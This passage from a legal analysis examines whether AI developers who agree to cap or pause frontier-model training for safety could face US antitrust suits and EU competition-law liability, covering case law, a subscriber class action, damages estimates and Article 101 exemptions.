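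Mondaq points out that agencies can issue guidance on how they read an existing exemption but cannot create a new one. Congress can, and it was considering one for college sport. In late September, five years after the NCAA lost *Alston*, the Senate voted 77–22 for a bill that would exempt the association from some antitrust claims.

### What the White House Accord authorises

On 29 September 2026, several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to meet regularly, set safety standards and adopt four layers of control. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee enforce any corrections. The accord is voluntary and has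 no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

A company can carry out all four controls without limiting its rivals' training. If its own auditors find a fault and its own board stops a run, the company has acted alone. Baker Botts describes nothing that would permit the companies to agree on a cap or a common date for resuming training.

A presidential ceremony could not give developers antitrust immunity. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their gasoline purchases. The Supreme Court said this approval gave no immunity because Congress had set a procedure for obtaining it and the companies had not followed it. Developers who agreed on a training limit at one of the accord's regular meetings would face the same problem, and a plaintiff could cite the meeting as the occasion when they agreed.

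## Defending the venture in court

Neither registration nor a letter from the agencies would stop a customer from suing the four developers. Their main defence would be that the training limit is ancillary to a real venture. They would probably have to prove this, and the court might not rule on it until a year or more after the complaint.

### Who has to prove that a restraint is ancillary

The federal government took a position on this in February 2026 in *Herzog v. Fluor Federal Services*, in a Florida federal court. Fluor had two disaster-recovery contracts with the Federal Emergency Management Agency and passed work to five other companies. John Herzog, a site inspector for one of them, says he repeatedly tried to move to the others and was told each time that an "anti-poaching mandate" prevented it. The companies asked the judge to dismiss his case, arguing in part that any such agreement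 was ancillary to their joint work for disaster victims.

The U.S. Department of Justice filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view of a case it is not part of. It took no position on whether the judge should dismiss the case, but it said the ancillary argument faced "an uphill battle". The Department reasoned that the doctrine is an affirmative defence, because it exempts some agreements from the per se rule and whoever claims an exemption normally has to prove it. A plaintiff therefore does not have to disprove the defence in the complaint, and a judge should dismiss a per se claim on this ground only if the plaintiff's own allegations show that the restraint passes the ancillary test.

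Few complaints would show that the venture's laboratory needed the cap. A lawyer suing the venture would allege that four rivals had agreed to cap their training, and would have no reason to mention that need.

Several appeals courts have treated the doctrine the same way. The Seventh Circuit called it a defence in *Deslandes*, and the Tenth Circuit made the NCAA prove that its television restrictions were effective and necessary. The Ninth Circuit held in *Freeman v. San Diego Association of Realtors* (2003) that an ancillary argument was not "a valid defense", and in *Aya* it described the doctrine as an exemption from the per se rule. The passages the Department quotes from these two Ninth Circuit opinions only imply that defendants carry the burden. The Department also points out that *Aya* ended at summary judgment, after both sides had gathered evidence.

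Defendants can reply that the plaintiff should bear the burden of proof. The Department relies on *FTC v. Morton Salt Co.* (1948), which concerned a price-discrimination statute with written exceptions. The ancillary restraints doctrine is not a written exception to Section 1. Judges developed it to decide which restraints are unreasonable, and the plaintiff normally has to prove unreasonableness. A court might still put the burden on developers, because they know far better than their customers why a laboratory might need a cap. If a jury found the evidence evenly balanced, the side with the burden would lose.

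David Lawrence was the Department's policy director at the time, and his name is on the statement. He later argued that the doctrine protects agreements to prevent a catastrophe. Under the statement's reasoning, the developers would have to prove that his argument applies to their venture.

### Separate contracts with one organiser

The *Herzog* defendants also called their agreement a "hybrid", because Fluor was the other companies' customer as well as their alleged competitor. The Third and Fourth Circuits had each recently declined to apply the per se rule to such agreements. The Department thought both courts were wrong. It argued that if competitors agree on how they will compete, a supply contract between some of them does not change that agreement.

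The same reasoning covers a company that organises an agreement among others. In *United States v. Apple, Inc.* (2015), the Second Circuit held Apple liable together with competing book publishers for an agreement Apple had helped to arrange.

The evaluation body might act as a mutual auditor under separate contracts with the developers. On the Department's reasoning, those contracts would give little protection if each developer signed on the understanding that the others would too. Customers might even sue the evaluation body as the organiser of the arrangement. A court in the Third or Fourth Circuit might be more lenient, but in *Aya* the Ninth Circuit treated an agreement between a contractor and its subcontractor as one between competitors.

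### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Mathur-Ashton's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (2026). They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

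The plaintiffs date the alleged agreement largely to 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they trace the coordination back to the July letter, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They allege that subscribers would get less for their money if models improved more slowly than they would have under competition. But they sued six days after the essay, before a slowdown could have had much effect on any product. They could seek an injunction against a threatened loss, but they would have to prove an actual loss to win damages.

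The Indian Express uses four car makers to explain why the plaintiffs object only to a joint slowdown. Each may decide to add a safety feature before it builds its next car, but they are not allowed to agree to put off building faster cars for several years. The complaint calls the developers' alleged agreement a "shortcut" that replaces "individual accountability" with collective restraint.

According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. This is a small concession, since the law generally protects such requests anyway. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, acknowledged the danger himself, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among technology companies controlled its safety.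 The developers would therefore gain little by proving that AI is dangerous, because the plaintiffs object to who decides what to do about it.

SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. As of December, no judge appears to have ruled on whether the complaint states a valid claim.

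Arbitration clauses could matter as much to the defense as any antitrust argument. Hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to recover part of a monthly subscription, so subscribers' claims are practical only as a group. In *American Express Co. v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause that barred group claims, even though proving the antitrust case would have cost each merchant more than it could win.

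### Whether a venture existed on 12 September

The four companies' most natural defence is that they never made an agreement. Under *Twombly*, the complaint must allege facts that plausibly suggest one. Altman's post of 12 September, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), specified neither a limit on training nor a date. A judge could read it as an opinion and a promise to let evaluators into OpenAI. The plaintiffs would answer that three rivals responded the same day, and that OpenAI later confirmed several weeks of talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

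A company that denies making any agreement cannot easily argue that the agreement served a joint venture. Federal procedure allows it to plead both defences, even though they are inconsistent. But to prove the venture defence, it would have to identify the restraint and explain why a collaboration needed it, and that evidence would undermine its denial.

The company would also need to point to a venture that existed on the date alleged. The closest candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, but SpaceXAI was not a member, and the Forum's agreement concerned sharing information, not training. The talks that OpenAI confirmed did not include SpaceXAI either, and companies that are only talking have not combined any resources.

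Founding a venture after agreeing to the limit would probably not help. Under *Polk Bros.*, a court judges a restraint as of its adoption, which works against companies that find a purpose later. Section 1 also treats the agreement itself as the violation. If the four had agreed in September to limit training and then opened a joint laboratory in January, the laboratory could justify a new limit, negotiated to meet its own needs, but only from January onwards. Subscribers could still claim for the earlier months, and they would cite the September agreement as a sign that the venture was a sham.

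### The research venture from complaint to verdict

The research venture's members could not deny their agreement, because they would have signed a contract. They might wait a long time for a verdict, as a separate antitrust case shows. Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025 over the use of ChatGPT on the iPhone. The judge refused to dismiss the case that November (Varona, 2025, *Apple, OpenAI Can't Yet Nix XAI Antitrust Suit, Judge Says*), and Apple settled in September 2026. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that the judge has scheduled OpenAI's jury trial for 15 March 2027, more than 18 months after the complaint. On that timetable, a twelve-month cap would have expired before a jury heard the case.

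The members would first ask the judge to dismiss the case, but the request would probably fail. They could point out that the complaint relies on their contract, in which they describe the laboratory and say that the research needs the cap. But at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and does not have to believe a defendant's explanation merely because it appears in a contract.

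In discovery, the two sides would then exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. The same kind of record could support either side.

| Record | Helps the members if it shows | Hurts them if it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the contract | Researchers asked for chips and staff, and the cap followed from their request | The members settled the cap first and added the research later |
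| Chip schedules | A planned training run needed the same chips as the laboratory | The chips freed by the cap sat idle or went to smaller runs |
| Board papers | Directors rejected narrower limits for technical reasons | Directors wanted the cap because they feared a rival's next model |
| Sales forecasts | The members expected the cap to cost them revenue | The members expected to keep prices higher for longer |
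| Messages between members | Researchers exchanged experimental results | Managers exchanged prices or release dates |

Legal advice is normally confidential, but members who told the court they had relied on it might have to disclose it. They would do better to have engineers write down the technical reasons for each restriction before signing the contract.

At summary judgment, the judge decides whether the evidence leaves a factual dispute that needs a trial. If the members have the burden of proof, they must produce evidence that the laboratory needed the cap. Their own figures would make this hard, since each member's contribution is small compared with the cost of one training run. Without stronger evidence, the judge could find the cap illegal per se without a trial on liability, because the contract proves the agreement and the cap's effects would be irrelevant. The judge could still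 uphold the rules on secrecy and staffing. The cap would go to trial only if credible witnesses disagreed about whether the research needed it.

At trial, the members would have to persuade the jury that the cap was ancillary. If they succeeded, the customers would have to prove harm under the rule of reason. Customers who had relied entirely on the per se rule, like the buyers in *Sulfuric Acid*, would then lose, so careful lawyers would plead both theories. On these facts, the customers would still have a strong case.

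### What the members could owe

Under the Clayton Act, successful private plaintiffs recover three times their loss, plus their legal fees. Registering the research venture would probably not reduce this amount, because the statute that limits damages for registered ventures does not cover the training cap.

Suppose the four developers have 90 million subscribers, divided in proportion to their market shares, and each subscriber pays $20 a month. The cap lasts twelve months, and a jury finds that delaying the models made each subscription worth 10% less than it would have been.

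| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total subscriptions | 90 million × $20 × 12 months | $21.6 billion |
| Subscribers' loss | 10% of $21.6 billion | $2.16 billion |
| Trebled damages | 3 × $2.16 billion | $6.48 billion |
| Loss of the smallest developer's subscribers | 5 million × $24 | $120 million |

Each subscriber would receive $72 before legal costs. The 10% figure would be the most disputed part of the case, because nobody can test the models that the developers did not train. Economists might estimate it from how quickly models improved before the cap, or from what developers outside the venture achieved during it. The members could answer that some runs would have failed, and that a subscriber who only drafts emails lost nothing. Once plaintiffs have proved that they suffered some loss, courts accept a reasonable estimate of its size.

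Subscribers are also only some of the customers. In the worked example of a catastrophe, the cap cost all customers $30 billion, which would be $90 billion after trebling.

Liability is joint, so the plaintiffs could collect the full $6.48 billion from any one member. For the smallest developer, that is 54 times what its own subscribers lost. In *Texas Industries, Inc. v. Radcliff Materials, Inc.* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company in this position cannot make the others contribute. If the three larger developers settled for $1 billion in total, courts would subtract that sum from the trebled damages, leaving the smallest liable for $5.48 billion. Each member would therefore be under pressure to settle before the others, even if it thought the cap was lawful.

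Customers could also ask for an injunction, including a preliminary one while the case continued. This may be the greater threat to developers who care mainly about the pause, because a judge could suspend the cap within months. The order would let members train but would not normally require them to, so a developer could still pause alone.

State attorneys general can sue for triple damages on behalf of their residents, though a court cannot award damages for the same loss twice. They can also sue under their own states' antitrust laws.

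An agreement that violates Section 1 can also be a crime. The maximum penalties are a $100 million fine for a company, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. A court may instead set a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the offence, which could reach $4.32 billion based on the subscribers' loss alone. Prosecutors would have to prove the offence, including criminal intent, beyond reasonable doubt. They usually reserve criminal charges for plainly naked agreements, such as secret price fixing. They would therefore be unlikely to charge executives over a published contract for real research, but a secret side agreement to delay new models would carry a much greater risk of prosecution.

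Such a secret would also be hard to keep, because the Department's leniency programme offers immunity from prosecution to the first company that reports a cartel and cooperates. A 2004 statute can limit that company's civil liability to the actual loss on its own sales. In this example, the smallest developer could cut its exposure from $6.48 billion to $120 million by reporting its partners first.

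## The same ventures under EU competition law

A training limit that survives an American lawsuit can still be unlawful in the EU. EU competition law applies to foreign companies that carry out an agreement in the EU, and to agreements made elsewhere that have foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects there. Four developers that sell models to European customers could not avoid EU law by signing their contract in California. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and courts apply the same rules.

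European courts apply a stricter test than American courts when deciding whether a restriction is ancillary. But they also let companies justify restrictions that an American court would condemn without hearing the reasons, so a venture that lost the ancillary argument in Europe could still try to justify the restriction.

### Article 101 and its exemption

The central rule, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that restrict competition by "object or effect". One of its examples is an agreement to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Whether a training run counts as production or research matters a lot under the American statute on research ventures but hardly matters in Europe, because a cap on training limits technical development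 either way.

An agreement restricts competition by object if it is so harmful by nature that nobody needs to prove its effects. In *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union gives price fixing, limits on production capacity and the sharing out of customers as the main examples. Judges examine the agreement's content, its economic and legal context, and its objective aims. For the most harmful kinds of agreement, they need to look only briefly at the context. Companies cannot avoid this finding by proving that they meant no harm to competition or had a legitimate purpose. If the agreement does not restrict competition by object, the authority has to show an actual or potential effect on competition.

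A good reason for an agreement helps little at this stage. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), Irish beef processors had more slaughtering capacity than they needed and planned to remove about a quarter of it, with the companies that stayed compensating those that left. They said they were rescuing their industry from overcapacity, much as the pipe makers in *Addyston Pipe* had claimed to be preventing ruinous competition. The Court of Justice held that the plan restricted competition by object, whatever else the processors hoped to achieve. The research venture's cap would probably be treated the same way, since it stops developers with 90% of sales from starting any new frontier run for a year.

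Unlike the American per se rule, that answer does not end the case. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving that benefit.
4. The companies do not gain the power to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

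The companies have to prove all four conditions. They avoid this burden if the restraint is ancillary, because ancillary restraints fall outside the prohibition. Companies therefore prefer to make that argument first.

### From a sauce business to hotel bookings

European judges, like Taft, began with the sale of a business. In *Remia* (1985), the Dutch food company Nutricia had sold a sauce business and promised not to compete with it for ten years. The Court of Justice accepted that the buyer needed some protection, because a seller who knew the business in detail could win back its old customers at once. But the Court upheld the Commission's decision to allow only four years.

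*Métropole télévision* (2001) applied the same idea to a joint venture. Several French broadcasters and their partners had founded TPS, a satellite television service, to compete with the dominant Canal+. The Commission accepted as ancillary the founders' promise not to compete with TPS for its first three years, but not a clause that gave TPS exclusive digital rights to their main channels for ten years. The EU's lower court agreed. Under its test, an ancillary restriction must be directly linked and subordinate to the main operation. It must also be objectively necessary and proportionate, so it may not last longer or reach further than the operation requires.

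The broadcasters had asked the judges to weigh the clause's benefits against its harm, as an American court would under the rule of reason. The judges refused, because Article 101(3) already provides for that weighing and would lose much of its purpose if courts did it under Article 101(1). The clause was lawful for three years only because the Commission had exempted it.

One lenient phrase in *Métropole* suggested that a restriction could count as necessary if the main operation would be "difficult or even impossible" without it. MasterCard relied on that phrase to defend its interchange fees, which a shop's bank pays to the cardholder's bank on each purchase. In *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a restriction is objectively necessary only if the main operation would be impossible without it, not merely harder or less profitable.

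MasterCard also objected that the Commission had compared its fees with a rule against setting the price after a purchase, because the banks would never have chosen that rule. The judges allowed the comparison because the alternative was realistic and the card system could have survived under it. Companies therefore cannot make a restriction necessary by refusing to work together without it.

The same court applied the test to Booking.com ten years later. Booking.com had prohibited hotels from offering lower prices elsewhere, and from 2015 it prohibited them only from doing so through their own sales channels, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-264/23* (2024). It feared that travellers would find a hotel on its site and then book directly at a lower price, leaving it without a commission. American judges had accepted this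 kind of free-riding argument in *Polk Bros.* and *Rothery*, but the Court of Justice held that companies can raise it only under Article 101(3). Booking.com was still operating in several member states that had already banned the clauses.

### Which training limits are objectively necessary

The research venture's cap fails this test more clearly than it fails the American test. The laboratory could study AI safety while the members trained models, even if it had fewer chips and less attention from senior researchers. The Commission could point to the secrecy and staffing rules as a realistic alternative even if the members refused to sign without the cap, because under *MasterCard* it would not have to show that they would have adopted those rules voluntarily.

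The ban on using one another's unpublished methods outside the laboratory has a better chance. In *Pronuptia* (1986), the Court of Justice let a franchisor of wedding-dress shops include clauses that kept its know-how from competitors, because it could not otherwise safely share that know-how with its franchisees. Developers who open their methods to rivals' researchers are in much the same position.

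Even the three-week freeze during testing, which an American court could well accept, is doubtful under EU law. A plaintiff would point out that the developer can give the body a saved copy and keep training the original. The body could then still finish its work, though its report would be out of date sooner. The freeze would be objectively necessary only if the body's main operation were certifying the latest version of a model still in training. A plaintiff would accept that description only if customers really used such certificates.

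The stop-on-fail rules are further from the test, since they take effect after the body has finished its work.

The merged training venture might do better in Europe than in America. If its jointly owned company operates as a lasting and independent business, the EU's merger rules apply to its creation. Under a 2005 Commission notice, a promise by controlling owners not to compete with such a company counts as necessary for as long as the company exists, provided it covers only the company's own field. The four members could then stop training above the threshold without having to defend that promise separately. The harder problem is that they would first need the Commission to clear a venture whose owners make 90% of sales. If the company existed only to train models for its four owners, it might not count as independent, and Article 101 would then apply to it directly.

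### The public-interest cases and the footballers' agreement

A second line of cases looks more promising for safety measures, because it allows for aims unrelated to competition. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar rule that protected lawyers' independence by prohibiting partnerships with accountants. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), it applied similar reasoning to anti-doping rules that two swimmers had challenged. Under these cases, a restriction can escape Article 101(1) if it pursues a legitimate public interest, is genuinely necessary for that purpose and goes no further than necessary.

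In three judgments on 21 December 2023, the Court held that *Wouters* cannot justify restrictions by object. *European Superleague Company* concerned the power of football's governing bodies to approve rival competitions, *International Skating Union* concerned penalties for skaters who entered unauthorised races, and *Royal Antwerp* concerned quotas for locally trained footballers. If a judge decides that a training limit restricts competition by object, the developers therefore cannot rely on *Wouters*, however serious the danger from AI.

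The Court of Justice returned to the boundary in *Tondela*, its first ruling on a standalone no-poach agreement, according to the law firm Ashurst. When COVID-19 suspended the 2019–20 season, Portugal's professional football clubs agreed not to hire any player who ended his contract because of the pandemic. The first division's clubs reached the agreement in a videoconference on 7 April 2020, and the league announced it the same day. Portugal's competition authority found that the agreement restricted competition by object, and the clubs appealed.

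The judges called the agreement a "manifest restriction" of competition for players. They said that a pandemic did not in itself excuse companies from Article 101, but they told the Portuguese court to take the circumstances into account. Ten rounds remained, many contracts were due to expire in June, and rich clubs could have hired their opponents' players before the season resumed. The agreement might therefore have protected competition on the pitch, even though it restricted competition in recruitment. The Portuguese court must decide whether this means the agreement was not a restriction by object. If so, the clubs may still have to justify its effects under the public-interest cases, and they bear the burden of proof.

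The headline of *Tondela Ruling* (2026), a post on a Spanish commercial-law blog, summarises the result as a ban on cartels "except if they are benign cartels". Clifford Chance's *When Is a No-Poach Agreement a ‘By-Object’ Restriction?* (2026) warns against reading too much into the judgment. That is the safer view, because the judges did not approve the agreement and required precise reasons from any court that declined to condemn it.

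*Tondela* gives developers a basis for arguing that the Hugging Face attack and the speed of AI progress are part of the context of a pause. But the judges also called an aim that promotes competition "fundamentally different" from one that is legitimate but neutral towards it, and this distinction hurts the developers' case. Stable squads help clubs compete because they make a league's results comparable. Preventing a catastrophe is a legitimate aim, but developers can compete without a pause, so safety is probably neutral under this test.

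An individual stop-on-fail rule has the best chance of benefiting from the public-interest cases. It does not fix the total amount of training, and a developer whose models pass can continue at full speed. If a court classified it as a restriction by effect for that reason, the members could try to prove that it was suitable, necessary and proportionate. They would first need to narrow the rule so that it applied only to the model that failed. *Tondela* extended this case law to any form of coordination between an association of companies and its members. The evaluation body might count as such an association, although its independence from the developers would make that less certain.

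### Clean diesel engines and inefficient washing machines

Two Commission decisions come close to addressing what competitors may agree about safety. In July 2021, the Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had limited competition in cleaning diesel exhaust. Their engineers had met regularly for five years to discuss AdBlue, a fluid injected into a car's exhaust to neutralise harmful nitrogen oxides. A larger tank lets a car use more fluid and so clean its exhaust more thoroughly. The companies could have done better than the law required, but they agreed on tank sizes and refill distances, so each could be confident that the others would not try to outdo it.

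The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, Clubic reports. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. This was the Commission's first decision against a cartel that limited only technical development, without fixing prices or dividing markets, and the Commission reduced the fines partly for that reason. The companies acknowledged their involvement, so the decision rests on firmer findings than the American car makers' 1969 consent decree.

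The Commission objected to only part of the companies' cooperation. It told them they could agree on a standard filler neck, discuss the fluid's quality and develop dosing software together. AI developers could similarly write common tests and build shared safety tools. They would break competition law if they agreed how good each company's product would be, even if they did so during lawful technical work.

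The second decision is much more helpful to them. In 1999, the Commission exempted an agreement in which washing-machine makers with more than 90% of European sales promised to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. Some customers would pay more for a machine, but they would save on electricity, and everyone would benefit from less pollution. The Commission estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. It thought that informing customers would not have worked as well, and it noted that the makers still competed on price, brand and performance.

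Both agreements limited what companies would make, but the car makers agreed not to exceed a standard, while the washing-machine makers agreed not to fall below one. A stop-on-fail rule resembles the washing-machine agreement, because it removes models that fail and leaves every developer free to build a safer one. The research venture's cap is more like the car makers' agreement, because it stops a developer from building a more capable model even if that model would also be safer. Developers could argue that capability itself is the danger, but they would then need evidence that models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations are dangerous as a class, similar to the energy ratings the washing-machine makers could cite.

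### The exemption for joint research

The EU also exempts some joint research in advance. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), companies whose agreement meets certain conditions do not have to prove the four points of Article 101(3) themselves. The regulation covers theoretical analysis, experiments and technical testing, whether the members use a joint team or entrust the work to someone else. The research venture's laboratory fits that description.

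The regulation covers competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25% when they sign, and the venture's four members have 90%. They could try to avoid this limit, which applies only to companies that compete in products the research might improve. Its example of work outside the limit is research not closely related to a specific product. Basic work on how models learn to deceive might fit that description, but the members hope to use the results in their frontier models, where they compete directly.

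The cap creates a separate problem because the regulation lists hardcore restrictions, which remove the exemption at any market share. Members may not limit one another's output or sales, with exceptions for products they make or sell jointly. They also may not restrict one another's research in a field unconnected with the project, or in the project's own field after the project ends. The research rule does not cover a cap on research in the project's own field while the project runs, so the members could argue that large training runs and safety research belong to one field. Even if they won that point, the cap would still limit the output of new models.

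According to the preceding regulation, available on EUR-Lex, joint research usually does not fall under Article 101(1), but it may if the companies promise not to do other research in the same field, because each gives up the chance to gain an advantage over the others.

The American statute leaves the cap unprotected but still covers the laboratory, whereas under the EU regulation one hardcore restriction removes the exemption from the whole agreement. Members that met the market-share limit would therefore risk losing their protection for harmless research if they added a cap to the same contract.

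Members must also give one another full access to the final results. That suits a laboratory, but it would be awkward for the evaluation body, whose members do not want rivals to see detailed reports on their unreleased models. An agreement that loses the exemption can still be lawful, but the developers have to assess it individually.

### Whether a training limit could earn an exemption

Article 101(3) is the last defence for the cap. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors accept that consumers may benefit as members of society and not only as users of a product. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel, for example, also breathe cleaner air. But these wider benefits count only to the extent that they reach consumers in the relevant market, and the part that reaches those consumers must be large enough to compensate them for the harm.

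This is more generous than the limits the American Antitrust Institute proposed, and the worked example of a catastrophe shows by how much. In that example, the cap cost customers $30 billion, while the losses it was expected to avoid were $2 billion for customers and $38 billion for everyone else. If half of that $38 billion would have fallen on people who also buy frontier models, customers would gain $21 billion in total, still $9 billion less than the cap cost them. The cap would fully compensate them only if their share of the $38 billion were at least about 74%.

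If the developers reached that figure, they would still have to meet the other conditions. The cap is not indispensable to the research, because the secrecy and staffing rules would help it almost as much as the cap would. The cap may be indispensable to reducing dangerous runs, since no other term would prevent them all. But it would also end the members' competition to build the next generation of frontier models for at least a year. The washing-machine makers could satisfy the fourth condition because they continued to compete over better machines. The research venture's members would compete mainly over existing models and smaller new ones.

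A narrow individual stop-on-fail rule has a real chance of exemption, because it would block few runs and developers would still compete to pass the tests first. The members would have to prove that the tests identify real dangers and that stopping the training would protect people better than publishing a failed result. The collective rule would be much harder to exempt, because it also stops models that have passed.

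The table sets out where the two systems are likely to treat the same term differently.

| Term | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Research venture's twelve-month cap | Probably illegal per se in the Ninth Circuit, with no hearing for its benefits | Probably a restriction by object, but the members may still argue for an exemption |
| Delay of one run that needs the laboratory's chips | Possibly ancillary | Not ancillary if the laboratory can work without those chips |
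| Three-week freeze during testing | Probably ancillary | Not ancillary if the body can test a saved copy |
| Narrow individual stop-on-fail rule | Uncertain under the ancillary test | Not ancillary, but possibly lawful on public-interest grounds or by exemption |
| Promise not to train outside the merged company | The members must show that it is ancillary | Lawful with the merger if the company is independent and the Commission clears it |
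| Safety benefits outside the market | Probably excluded | Counted as far as they reach customers in the market |

### What the Commission can tell developers in advance

Since 2004, companies have had to assess their own agreements and can no longer ask the Commission for an exemption before they sign. But the Commission can give informal guidance on novel or unresolved questions. Under a notice it revised in 2022, it considers whether guidance would serve the EU's interest and does not answer hypothetical questions, so developers would need a firm plan. They would also have to disclose the plan's terms. The Commission publishes its guidance letters after agreeing with the companies on which business secrets to remove.

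The Commission has used this power for cooperation that expands supply or spreads new technology. In April 2020, it assured makers of generic medicines that they could coordinate to prevent shortages of drugs for COVID-19 patients. In July 2025, it answered questions from port operators who wanted to buy electric equipment together and from car makers who wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group. A common safety test would be a natural subject for such a letter, and a much more familiar one than an agreement to train fewer models.

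A guidance letter does not bind national authorities or any court, and the Commission may re-examine the agreement, though it would take its letter into account. Article 10 of the EU's 2003 enforcement regulation also lets the Commission formally declare, where the public interest requires it, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. National courts may not then rule against that decision. Companies have no right to demand such a declaration, and the Commission has apparently never issued one.
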